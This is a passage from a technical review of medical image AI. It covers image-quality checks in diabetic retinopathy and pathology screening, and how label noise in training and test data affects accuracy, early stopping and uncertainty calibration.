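Their quality check is simpler than a trained gradability classifier. It measures nine features of the photograph, including sharpness, brightness and contrast, and rejects the photograph if their combination is more unusual than in 99% of a set of ordinary photographs. The check takes 27 milliseconds, compared with 199 for the 20 dropout passes that estimate uncertainty.

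On 640 ordinary test photographs, the quality features barely helped predict which decisions were unsafe. A risk score learned from several uncertainty measures had an AUC of 0.747. Adding the quality features to a slightly larger set of evidence raised the AUC by only 0.006, which could be due to chance. Since 36% of the decisions were unsafe, most of the errors presumably came from hard cases or the network's weaknesses, and few from bad photographs.

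The result was very different when Sulman and colleagues artificially degraded the photographs. Under severe blur, the share of unsafe decisions doubled to 72%, but the average risk score fell from 0.357 to 0.125 and mutual information barely changed. The risk score also fell under the most severe compression, overexposure and loss of contrast, although it rose on darkened or cropped photographs. About 79% of the test eyes were abnormal, so a network that called every blurred eye normal would be unsafe about 79% of the time. The observed 72% is close to that figure, which is consistent with blur hiding signs of disease.

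Sulman and colleagues set the system to give an unsafe decision without human review on no more than 5% of photographs. Under the worst kind of degradation, this share reached 53.1% without the quality check and 28.0% with it. The 28.0% came from severe loss of contrast, which the nine features only partly detected. For a weaker version of the network, the check reduced the share from 60.2% to 7.7%.

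This is good evidence that uncertainty cannot replace a quality check when images are badly degraded. But the test favours the check, because the check directly measures blur, brightness and contrast. Real photographs have other faults, and no human reader graded the quality of the test images.

*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) compared uncertainty with human quality grades for brain scans, although its software outlined the hippocampus and did not make a diagnosis. The correlations between quality grade and uncertainty were 0.30 to 0.36. Uncertainty was higher for unusable scans than for medium-quality ones, but did not differ significantly between medium and good scans. Uncertainty may therefore respond to the worst images but give little warning about moderately poor ones.

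### Can other researchers reproduce the results?

Pathologists also need quality checks, because slides may contain out-of-focus areas, folded tissue, air bubbles and pen marks. In *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026) rebuilt a published artefact detector from its written description. The detector learns what clean tissue looks like. It then adds noise to each patch of a slide, tries to remove it, and flags the areas it reconstructs badly.

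One of the original findings held up. Adding a training objective for separating clean patches from patches with artefacts raised the detector's F1 score from 0.673 to 0.688. (F1 combines the share of artefacts found with the share of flagged areas that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) A second training run gave a similar gain.

In the original paper, the new detector scored higher than a rival, GrandQC (0.784 to 0.762), but the rebuilt version scored lower (0.688 to 0.755). Neither ranking is statistically reliable. Four of the 24 test slides contain 70% of the artefact pixels that count towards the score, so the test is about as informative as one with six equally weighted slides.

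Moutselos and Maglogiannis also found a problem in a step that the original description left out. A detector has to ignore the blank glass around the tissue, so they added a filter that keeps only pixels dark or colourful enough to be tissue. Blur makes tissue paler and less colourful, so the filter removed 41.4% of the out-of-focus area but only 2.6% of the air bubbles. The detector found 89% of the out-of-focus area when they excluded what the filter had removed, but 53% when they included it. Automatic cropping or filtering could make other quality checks look better than they are in the same way, by removing the worst images before the check is evaluated.

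### What strict and lenient checks cost

In the best-known study of a strict image-quality check, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses using Google's retinopathy system in 11 clinics in Thailand. They found that clinics with limited resources could not always produce photographs that met the system's quality thresholds.

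*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected image and thought the extra appointment unnecessary.

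During the study, the researchers replaced automatic referral for ungradable images with a review by eye specialists, who looked at the images alongside the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a needless journey, lost work and worry, but it took up specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save.

A later deployment of Google's technology in India still rejected more photographs as ungradable for retinopathy than human graders did. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients the system had screened. The system rejected 20.9% of their photographs, and the graders rejected 13.1%. The system's rejection rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients.

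Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and used drops to widen the pupils if all three failed the quality check. The system then referred anyone who still had an ungradable eye. Google had made the check strict so that the disease classifier would receive better images. The classifier detected 97.0% of severe or proliferative cases on gradable photographs and labelled the rest as moderate, so the system still referred them. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that ungradable photographs place a significant burden on patients and health services, and note that each institution could adjust the threshold.

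A check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes another Indian programme, in which human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable but the software rejected only 4 of those 50. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which themselves need attention.

In *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023) tested a system in Dominica that normally prompts the operator to retake poor photographs. They ran the software only after the patients had left, so nobody could respond to the prompts, and it graded every photograph. A human grader could not read the photographs of either eye in 52 of the 587 patients. The study's figures imply that the software found no referable disease in 20 of those 52, although all 20 needed to see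 an ophthalmologist.

Staff may also relax their standards when the number of poor photographs rises. At the Navarre hospital, NaIA-RD labelled 12.2% of patients' photograph sets ungradable in 2019, 20.9% in 2021 and 7% in 2023. General practitioners did not refer more patients during the peak. Pinto and colleagues report that these doctors looked for disease in photographs they would previously have called ungradable, which kept the ophthalmologists' workload down. Pinto and colleagues suggest that screening software could have an adjustable quality threshold for such periods.

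A strict check can also make a disease classifier look more accurate than the whole screening system is. In Dominica, sensitivity was 77.5% when Kemp and colleagues counted ungradable patients as needing referral, and 81.4% when they excluded the 52 patients with two ungradable eyes. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies excluded ungradable images from their results. To compare such systems fairly, clinics also need to know how many patients each one rejected and how many of those were later found to have disease.

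## How does accuracy fall as the share of wrong training labels rises?

The fall in accuracy depends on more than the share of wrong training labels. In one pathology benchmark, a network trained with half its labels wrong peaked at 94% accuracy but fell to 52% by the end of training. When errors are random, a network can still learn the correct general pattern, and most of the loss of accuracy comes later, when it starts to fit individual wrong labels. Errors that follow a pattern do more harm because the network learns that pattern too.

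### Two limits for random errors

With K classes and symmetric noise at a rate of ε, the right label is the most common one as long as its share, 1 − ε, exceeds the share of each wrong label:

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1), or equivalently ε < (K − 1)/K

This limit on the share of wrong labels is 50% for two classes, 80% for the five retinopathy grades and 88.9% for nine classes. Below it, wrong labels would not reduce the accuracy of a network that learned only the most common label for each kind of image.

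The same limit holds when an image leaves real doubt about its class. If p is the true probability of a class, the probability q that the image carries that class's label is:

q = ε/(K − 1) + s × p, where s = 1 − εK/(K − 1)

Below the limit, s is positive, so the class with the highest p also has the highest q. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this to prove that a network trained on noisy labels approaches the best possible accuracy as its training set grows. The proof requires the network's probabilities to converge to the true frequencies of the noisy labels, but the noise rate can be unknown.

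Hospitals have limited data, and label noise increases the number of examples they need. Noise shrinks the difference between two classes' probabilities by the factor s, and the number of examples needed to detect a difference is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size. The table gives the resulting increase in examples needed, a multiplier of roughly 1/s².

| Noise rate (%) | Examples needed, two classes | Examples needed, nine classes |
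|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
| 20 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 40 | 25 times | 3.3 times |
| 50 | No number is enough | 5.2 times |
| 80 | No number is enough | 100 times |

Accuracy has a different limit when a network memorises its training labels. Suppose the network gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If the two images truly belong to the same class, the copied label is correct with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate. Accuracy on a clean test set is then about 80% at a noise rate of 20%, and 50% at a noise rate of 50%.

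Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue more generally, in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, that a network with enough capacity to fit all its noisy labels will assign class j to images of true class i as often as the training labels did. From this they derive a formula for accuracy that matches other researchers' earlier published results. The formula assumes that the network would be almost perfect if its labels were clean.

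The two limits are compatible because the condition in Priebe's proof is not met by a network that memorises its training labels. The condition is that the network's probabilities converge to the frequencies of labels among similar images, but a network that memorises fits its probabilities to individual labels.

### How a network comes to memorise

In standard training, each image's influence on the network is roughly one minus the probability that the network gives to the image's recorded label. If a training set has 1,000 images in nine classes and the network starts by giving every class a probability of 1/9, each image has an influence of 0.89. With 200 images mislabelled, the 800 correct labels contribute a total of 711 and the 200 wrong ones 178. The wrong labels for each true class are also spread over the other eight classes, so their effects partly cancel out.

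Now suppose the network has learned the general pattern and gives the true class a probability of 0.95. Each correctly labelled image exerts a pull of only 0.05, for a total of 40, while each mislabelled image exerts a pull of about 0.99, for a total of almost 200. The wrong labels now have the larger total pull, and the network can fit them only by memorising each mislabelled image.

This arithmetic fits the experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, in which networks learned simple patterns first and memorised individual examples later. Early stopping uses this delay by keeping a checkpoint from before memorisation begins. Developers usually choose that checkpoint by tracking accuracy on a separate validation set.

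### Testing both limits on pathology images

The most useful test comes from LNMBench, Ma and colleagues' benchmark of label noise in medical images. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on 89,996 images of bowel tissue in nine classes (PathMNIST), and repeated each run three times. The "best" accuracy comes from the checkpoint that did best on the clean test set, so it is slightly too high. The "last" accuracy is an average over the final epochs (passes through the training data).

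The benchmark's description of symmetric noise is inconsistent. In the text, the new label is drawn at random from all nine classes, including the true one, so some selected labels would stay the same. The formula gives each wrong class a probability of ε/(K − 1), which is correct only if the draw excludes the true class. The two versions produce different shares of correct labels, and therefore different predictions about a network that memorises its training labels.

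| Stated noise rate (%) | Correct labels if the draw excludes the true class (%) | Correct labels if the draw includes it (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Last accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80.0 | 82.2 | 94.4 | 84.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 55.6 | 93.8 | 52.3 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |

Best accuracy barely changed between noise rates of 20% and 50%, as the first limit predicts. Last accuracy was within about four percentage points of the memorisation estimate on either reading. At 50% noise, last accuracy was more than 41 points below best accuracy, so the result depended on when training stopped.

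The results at 90% suggest that the draw excluded the true class. If the draw had included it, 20% of the images in each class would have kept the right label and each wrong label would have had 10%. The right label would still have been the most common, and by the inverse-square rule the training set would have been worth about 900 clean images, probably enough to do much better than 13%. If the draw excluded the true class, the right label would have 10% and each wrong label 11.25%, because 90% is just above the limit of 88.9%. A network that learned this pattern perfectly would always choose a wrong label. This fits the result for CoDis, one of the noise-robust methods in the benchmark, which ended with an accuracy of 1.6%, far below the 11% expected from guessing.

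A developer has no clean test set for finding the best checkpoint, so Ma and colleagues also chose the checkpoint using a validation set whose labels were noisy too. Accuracy was then 91.3% at 20% noise and 93.0% at 50%, so early stopping recovered most of the lost accuracy without any verified labels. It worked here because the validation set had about 10,000 images and because random label errors lower the measured accuracy of every checkpoint but largely preserve the checkpoints' ranking.

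Final accuracy can be higher or lower than the memorisation estimate. On microscope images of blood cells with 20% of the labels wrong, ordinary training ended at 93.3% accuracy, only 1.4 points below its best and well above the estimated 80%. The label errors were instance-dependent, and the network may not have fitted all of them by the end of training.

### When errors favour one wrong class

Symmetric noise is the easiest kind to survive because the wrong labels are spread thinly. Let r be the share of a class's wrong labels that fall on its most popular wrong class. The right label is then the most common one when:

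1 − ε > r × ε, or equivalently ε < 1/(1 + r)

If all the wrong labels fall on one class, r is 1 and the limit drops to 50%, however many classes there are. Most errors in grading retinopathy fall on a neighbouring grade. If 80% of the wrong labels on mild cases were "no retinopathy", the limit for those cases would be 56%, compared with 80% for symmetric noise.

Priebe and colleagues tested an extreme form of label noise on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, moving a share of each class's labels to the next class. The networks tolerated this until the noise rate approached 50%. With symmetric noise, accuracy fell very slowly until the rate approached 90%, the limit for ten classes.

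In LNMBench's instance-dependent noise, a wrong label is usually a trained network's second choice. With 20% of PathMNIST labels wrong in this way, ordinary training reached 93.3% accuracy at its best checkpoint and 86.0% at the end of training. With 50% wrong, the figures were 76.6% and 56.5%, and the best checkpoint was 17 points worse than under symmetric noise at the same rate. For many kinds of image, the right label and one wrong label must have been almost equally common, so the general pattern in the labels was misleading.

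Early stopping cannot help a network when labelling errors are concentrated in hard images. Suppose a training set includes 1,000 photographs of diseased eyes, 750 clear and 250 blurred. The grader misses the disease in 5% of the clear photographs and 65% of the blurred ones, so 200 labels are wrong, a noise rate of 20%. A network that learned the most common label for each kind of photograph would detect disease in the clear photographs and miss it in the blurred ones, giving a sensitivity of 75%. A network that memorised the labels would have a sensitivity of about 80%. LNMBench does not test this situation.

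With two classes, errors in one direction also shift the decision threshold. If graders label 20% of diseased eyes as healthy and 2% of healthy eyes as diseased, a network that learns the label frequencies will estimate the chance of a "diseased" label as 0.02 + 0.78p, where p is the true chance of disease. This passes 0.5 only when p passes 0.615, so the network misses more disease. Priebe and colleagues quote an older result for this case, which gives the factor by which the lowest achievable error rate can grow:

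1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β))

Here α and β are the noise rates of the two classes. In the example the factor is 1.6, so an error rate of 5% could become 8%. But the ranking of the patients does not change, so AUC is unaffected and a lower threshold would restore the lost sensitivity. A study that reports only AUC would therefore show no harm from this kind of noise, even though accuracy would fall.

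In *Investigating the impact of class-dependent label noise in medical image classification*, Khanal, Hasan and colleagues (2023) left one class clean and shuffled labels among the others. They used PathMNIST and a set of CT images of 11 organs, and chose checkpoints with a clean validation set. Accuracy on the noisy classes started at about 90%, fell gradually until 80% of their labels were wrong, and then dropped steeply. This closely matches the first limit, which is 90% wrong labels for the ten shuffled organs and 87.5% for the eight shuffled tissues.

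Noise in the other classes hardly affected the clean class when it was an organ that looks unlike the rest, such as the left lung. When the clean class was a tissue, its accuracy varied widely from run to run, and for smooth muscle it rose as the other labels got worse. Khanal and colleagues suggest that the noise acted as a regulariser, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. A simpler possible explanation is that smooth muscle became the safest answer for images that could show either it or another tissue, because the other tissue's labels were scattered over eight classes. The network would then find more of the smooth muscle but also wrongly apply that label to other tissues. Khanal and colleagues report only the share of each class that the network found, which does not count these false alarms.

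### Why the clinical studies disagree

*Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), is often cited as evidence that even a little label noise is harmful. The researchers trained a 121-layer network from random weights to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. They used 15,783 X-rays from two Korean hospitals, with every label checked by a radiologist against a CT scan, and samples of the same size from two public collections, NIH and CheXpert. They flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels and kept the checkpoint that did best on unaltered validation labels. The table shows how much AUC fell compared with training on unflipped labels, with negative numbers indicating improvements.

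| Labels flipped (%) | CT-checked X-rays | NIH | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.097 | −0.020 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.107 | −0.041 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.048 |
| 16 | 0.197 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 32 | 0.176 | 0.111 | 0.028 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that networks are extremely sensitive to label noise, and that the public datasets seem robust to it only because their labels were already poor. Their radiologist agreed with about two thirds of a sample of NIH labels and about four fifths of the CheXpert labels.

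The loss at 2% is hard to explain by the wrong labels alone. By the inverse-square rule, flipping 2% of two-class labels does about as much harm as removing 8% of the images, which should not lower AUC by 0.097. Most of the loss was already present at 1%, and 32% wrong labels did less harm than 16%. Jang and colleagues trained for only 20 epochs, which they say was sometimes too few for accuracy to level off, and they call for repeated training runs. An unusually good run with clean labels could explain much of the early drop.

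The significance tests do not settle the question either. By these tests, harm begins at 2% wrong labels, because the loss of 0.080 at 1% had a P value of 0.08. But with about 3,300 test images, a loss that large should be far outside the sampling error. For CheXpert, the reported P value is 0.86 for a loss of 0.048 but below 0.001 for a smaller loss of 0.028.

*Epoch-wise label attacks for robustness against label noise* (Gündel and Maier, 2019), a smaller study, found a gentler decline when classifying chest X-rays for tuberculosis with a similar network pretrained on everyday photographs. It used 560 of its 800 X-rays for training. AUC fell from 0.924 with clean labels to about 0.894 with 10% of the labels flipped, 0.835 with 20% and 0.809 with 30%. By the inverse-square rule, 560 images with 30% of their labels flipped are equivalent to only about 90 clean ones, so a substantial loss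 is plausible.

Gündel and Maier's result at 50% wrong labels is a check on how reliable these figures are. Flipping half of all two-class labels at random removes all the information in them, so AUC should be about 0.5, but it was 0.775. They may have let some correct label information back in by choosing the checkpoint using 80 correctly labelled validation images. Chance may also have contributed, since an AUC measured on 160 test images can easily be off by 0.05.

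The same caution applies to their remedy, which flips a new random quarter of the labels in each epoch so that no wrong label stays fixed long enough for the network to memorise it. With 30% of the original labels wrong, this raised AUC from 0.809 to 0.918. However, AUC with the remedy was only 0.883 when 20% of the labels were wrong, and 0.846 when 50% were wrong and the labels therefore held no information.

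The curve is clearer for CT scans. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, trained a vision-language model in two stages. They first trained an image network to detect findings, using labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports, and then aligned it with a text network. They flipped a growing share of the labels and measured the average AUC over all findings after each stage.

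| Labels flipped (%) | AUC after the first stage | AUC after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| 20 | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| 40 | 0.529 | 0.775 |
| 60 | 0.416 | 0.767 |
| 80 | 0.201 | 0.789 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.826 |

When every label was flipped, the first-stage network tended to rank patients backwards. Its AUC was 0.135, which would become 0.865 if the ranking were reversed. AUC should therefore fall to 0.5 when half the labels are wrong, and it did so at about that point. After the second stage, AUC was lowest when about half the labels were wrong and higher when almost none or almost all were. This is probably because a network trained on reversed labels still learns to tell diseased scans from healthy ones, and the second stage can reverse the ranking.

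The first-stage AUC fell early, reaching 0.529 at a noise rate of 40%. One reason may be that most findings are rare. If 5% of scans show a finding, flipping 20% of the labels gives 19% of all scans a false positive label and leaves only 4% with a true positive label, so more than four fifths of the positive labels are wrong. Flipping just 2% would make 28% of them wrong. The same noise rate can therefore corrupt a much larger share of the positive labels for a rare disease than for a common one.

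More realistic errors did much less damage. Many labels in this project were "uncertain", a category that included findings the report did not mention. Training normally ignored these labels. When Li and colleagues changed them all to "absent", first-stage AUC fell only from 0.856 to 0.828. Radiologists tend not to mention findings that are absent, so most of the new labels were probably right. Changing them all to "present" reduced AUC to 0.785, and assigning them at random reduced it to 0.770.

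Wrong labels barely reduced accuracy in one pathology study. Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2022), in *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data*, trained a classifier on 3,769 colon slides from two hospitals, using labels that software had extracted from pathologists' reports. At least one label was wrong on 25% of the slides from one hospital and 15% from the other. Accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 91.2% for the same network trained on manual labels. On public test images, neither kind of label gave consistently better results.

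These noise rates are lower than they seem. Each slide has five yes-or-no labels, and the software got 93.3% and 95.0% of the individual labels right at the two hospitals, so ε was between 5% and 7%. Accuracy also counts all five labels, and most are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would score about 78%, which leaves little room for differences to appear. F1, which depends more on finding the positive labels, differed slightly more than accuracy, at 0.769 compared with 0.779. The network also had few opportunities to memorise labels, because Marini and colleagues kept its pretrained image layers fixed and trained only the small layers that followed.

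These differences in method explain much of the disagreement about how harmful label noise is. Wei and colleagues found in their review that most studies reported substantial harm when researchers did nothing about the noise, especially with small datasets. The inverse-square rule is one reason for this. A pretrained network can tolerate a high noise rate if the training set is large, the errors are random and training stops at a well-chosen point. Training a network from scratch on a few hundred images, or on labels that consistently miss the same disease, is much riskier.

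### How much do noise-robust methods help?

LNMBench compares ordinary training with ten methods designed for noisy labels. T-Revision estimates the transition matrix of the label errors and uses it to correct the training. SCE (symmetric cross-entropy) adds a loss term that limits any one label's influence on the network. Co-teaching trains two networks, each on the images whose labels the other fits most easily. This method requires the noise rate to determine how many images to leave out.

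The table shows accuracy on PathMNIST with half of the labels wrong. "Chosen" is the checkpoint selected with the noisy validation set.

| Method | Symmetric, chosen (%) | Symmetric, last (%) | Instance-dependent, chosen (%) | Instance-dependent, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0 | 52.3 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| T-Revision | 87.2 | 52.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| SCE | 94.3 | 58.8 | 90.4 | 56.2 |
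| Co-teaching | 87.7 | 82.8 | 89.6 | 86.5 |

At the last checkpoint, accuracy falls much more slowly with Co-teaching as the share of wrong labels rises, and it is about 30 points higher than with ordinary training under both kinds of noise. Much of this advantage disappears when ordinary training stops at a sensible time. Under symmetric noise, ordinary training with a chosen checkpoint was more accurate than Co-teaching at any stage in the table. Under instance-dependent noise, stopping early was not enough by itself, but combining it with SCE raised accuracy by 14 points. T-Revision did worse than ordinary training under instance-dependent noise, probably because it assumes that every image in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled.

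No method rescued training at a noise rate of 90%. The highest accuracy at any checkpoint was below 30%.

When class sizes are unequal, methods for handling wrong labels can lower accuracy. On skin lesions with 20% instance-dependent label noise, ordinary training ended at 80.0% accuracy, Co-teaching at 73.1% and DivideMix, which treats suspect images as unlabelled, at 66.7%. About two thirds of the images show ordinary moles, so DivideMix did no better than answering "mole" every time. Early in training, Co-teaching excluded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes, and it never recognised either class afterwards.

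Ma and colleagues also tested three datasets with naturally occurring label errors. DRTiD has 1,600 training retinal photographs graded by community health workers, and a test set graded by expert consensus. Kaggle DR+ is a version of the Kaggle retinal collection that ophthalmologists have re-graded. For CheXpert, the task was to pick one of five chest conditions. They also modified DISC, an existing method that gradually relabels suspect images. Their additions, called MedSSL, include a separate confidence threshold for each class, which keeps more images of rare diseases in training.

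| Method | DRTiD, chosen / last (%) | Kaggle DR+, chosen / last (%) | CheXpert, chosen / last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.4 / 46.4 | 67.2 / 65.6 | 34.3 / 37.1 |
| SCE | 55.1 / 56.0 | 65.5 / 65.9 | 38.2 / 40.5 |
| Co-teaching | 36.9 / 38.3 | 62.8 / 62.4 | 35.8 / 35.3 |
| DISC | 44.3 / 45.2 | 53.9 / 54.0 | 33.6 / 31.4 |
| DISC with MedSSL | 58.2 / 57.2 | 68.9 / 68.5 | 41.2 / 40.7 |

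Co-teaching, which was very effective against artificial noise, did worse than ordinary training on both retinal datasets. Among methods evaluated at a chosen checkpoint, ordinary training had the highest accuracy on DRTiD, although its lead over modified DISC was within the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues write that only SCE beat ordinary training at the last checkpoint on DRTiD, but their results show that three other standard methods did too, one of them by just 0.4 points.

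These results cannot show how much the real label errors reduced accuracy, because the benchmark does not include the same networks trained on expert labels for the same images. The 59% accuracy on DRTiD could be due to bad labels, a small training set or the difficulty of five-step grading. The comparison also leaves out methods designed for medical images, such as QMix, which handles poor images and wrong labels together. For now, the best-supported advice is to track validation accuracy, stop training early, and try a robust loss before more complex methods.

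### Errors in the test labels

Wrong test labels can create an apparent fall in accuracy or hide a real one. With two classes, suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of a, and a share e of the test labels are wrong at random. The classifier matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 95% would score 0.855 + 0.005, or 86%, and a perfect classifier would score 90%. Differences in accuracy between classifiers are also multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so two classifiers with true accuracies of 95% and 90% would score 86% and 82%. A developer who knows the error rate can calculate the true accuracy from the score: (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95.

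Developers often set aside part of the same noisy collection for testing. Chen and colleagues derive the accuracy that a memorising network would then appear to have:

measured accuracy = (1 − ε)² + ε²/(K − 1)

The next table applies this to nine classes. It also includes an ideal network that learns the general pattern and ignores the noise.

| Noise rate (%) | Ideal network, clean test (%) | Ideal network, noisy test (%) | Memorising network, clean test (%) | Memorising network, noisy test (%) |
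|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 28 |

If the test set also contains wrong labels, an ideal network appears to lose accuracy steadily as their share rises, even though its predictions don't change. The resulting curve looks just like that of a network that memorises its wrong training labels and is tested on clean ones.

Random errors in the test labels shrink differences in AUC as well, by the same factor of 1 − 2e when the two classes are equally common. This may be another reason Jang and colleagues saw so little harm on the public X-rays, which they tested using the collections' own labels. If between 20% and 35% of those labels were wrong at random, a true AUC loss of 0.10 would appear as 0.03 to 0.06.

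All these formulas assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the errors in the test labels. But the same readers or software often label both the training and the test images. Suppose they miss a faint form of disease on 10% of images, and the classifier learns to miss it too. If the classifier is right on 95% of the other images, it will match 95.5% of the recorded labels, but its true accuracy will be 85.5%. Systematic errors can therefore make a classifier look better than it is. They can also mislead a developer who uses a noisy validation set to choose a checkpoint. On CheXpert, the checkpoint chosen this way for ordinary training was nearly three points worse than the last one.

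Wei and colleagues therefore recommend verified labels for evaluation, even in projects that do nothing else about label noise. A test set of 500 carefully labelled images is enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within about two percentage points. If 10% of the labels in a two-class test set were wrong at random, the same classifier would score about 86%, however many images the set contained.

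## What do wrong training labels do to uncertainty?

Random errors in the training labels can make a network's confidence far too low while barely changing its diagnoses. In one pathology experiment, a network was still about 96% accurate after researchers flipped a quarter of its training labels, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.02 to 0.27. Errors that follow a pattern can instead make a network miss disease without making it much less confident. Low uncertainty is therefore no evidence that the labels are correct, though high uncertainty is weak evidence that some are wrong.

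### Random errors add doubt to every case

Suppose a photograph has a true probability p of showing disease, and each training label is wrong with probability ε. A network that learns how often each label occurs will output the label frequency given earlier, which for two classes is:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

With p = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, the output is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.2 = 0.794. Predictive entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.51 nats, although the photograph is as clear as before.

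| True probability | Output at 20% noise | Entropy of true probability (nats) | Entropy of output (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 0.056 | 0.509 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.325 | 0.573 |
| 0.70 | 0.620 | 0.611 | 0.664 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Uncertainty increases most for the clearest cases, and confidence cannot exceed 1 − ε, which is 0.8 here. The classifier gives a mislabelled photograph the same output as a correctly labelled one that looks like it, so the added uncertainty does not show which photographs are mislabelled.

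Label noise can leave the ranking of cases unchanged, because q always rises with p. An ideal network would have the same accuracy-rejection curve with or without the noise. A real network estimates q from limited data, and the noise compresses the range of q, so an error of 0.03 in q corresponds to an error of 0.05 in p. These errors can change the order of cases with similar probabilities.

Labelling errors that are more common in one class than the other change how even an ideal network ranks cases by confidence. In the earlier example, where graders labelled 20% of diseased eyes as healthy and 2% of healthy eyes as diseased, the output was 0.02 + 0.78p. An eye that is certainly diseased gets a confidence of 0.80. An eye with a 20% chance of disease gets an output of 0.176, so the network calls it healthy with a confidence of 0.824. A clinic that referred the cases with the lowest confidence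 first would therefore refer the certainly diseased eye before the uncertain one.

Label noise also makes disagreement between networks harder to detect. If half the networks give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, mutual information is 0.368 nats. With 20% of the training labels flipped at random, they would give 0.74 and 0.26, and mutual information would fall to 0.120 nats. But networks also learn less from noisy labels, which should make them disagree more, so mutual information could rise or fall overall.

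Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues (2024) found that corrupting the labels in *Arctique*, a collection of artificial colon tissue images, raised the uncertainty of segmentation networks, mostly the aleatoric part. Uncertainty was high where cell labels were missing, but it did not reveal where the networks had wrongly merged neighbouring cells.

### Memorising makes a network too sure

When 20% of the training labels are wrong, a network that has memorised the labels is right about 80% of the time on clear images but can be almost 100% confident. A network that has learned the label frequencies is always right on these images but only 80% confident. Both have an ECE of 0.20, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction.

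Averaging several memorising networks could turn overconfidence into underconfidence. If five networks copied wrong labels independently of each other, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time, but on average only 81% of the networks would agree with that vote. Real ensemble members learn from the same wrong labels and probably share many errors, so averaging them would improve accuracy less.

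Early stopping limits memorisation but does not guarantee good calibration, according to an analysis by Olmin and Lindsten cited in *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024). The derivation above suggests one reason, since a network can learn the shrunken probabilities before it memorises anything.

### Flipped labels on lymph-node slides

The fullest medical experiment is by Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift*. They used 50 lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, taken from the Camelyon17 collection. The slides came from five Dutch clinics, which used three kinds of scanner. They cut the slides into tiles and trained networks to classify each tile as tumour or non-tumour. They compared eight variants: a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, variational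 inference, test-time augmentation, and an ensemble version of each.

The original training set left out tiles with tumour covering less than a quarter of their area, because pathologists often disagree about where a tumour ends. Mehrtens and colleagues made a second set by adding these tiles, labelled as tumour. They also made two noisy copies of the second set. In one, each tile's label had a 25% chance of being flipped. In the other, only tumour tiles at the border of an annotated tumour had that chance. They tested all the networks on the original test set, with no labels flipped.

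The table gives the range over the eight variants, using median results over the test slides.

| Training labels | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5–98.1 | 82.4–86.9 | 0.014–0.024 |
| Border tiles added | 96.0–96.8 | 80.6–86.0 | 0.039–0.059 |
| Border tiles added, 25% of all labels flipped | 93.0–95.6 | 79.3–83.8 | 0.263–0.277 |
| Border tiles added, 25% of border tumour labels flipped | 96.8–97.5 | 76.6–81.1 | 0.041–0.053 |

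With uniform flips, almost all the calibration error must be underconfidence. A classifier that is 95.6% accurate can be overconfident by at most 4.4 percentage points on average, which would give an ECE of 0.044. The shrinkage formula predicts a gap of ε(2p − 1) for each case, or 0.23 on average at this accuracy. The measured values are somewhat higher, possibly because Mehrtens and colleagues balanced the two classes for training but not for testing, which could further lower confidence in the common non-tumour answers.

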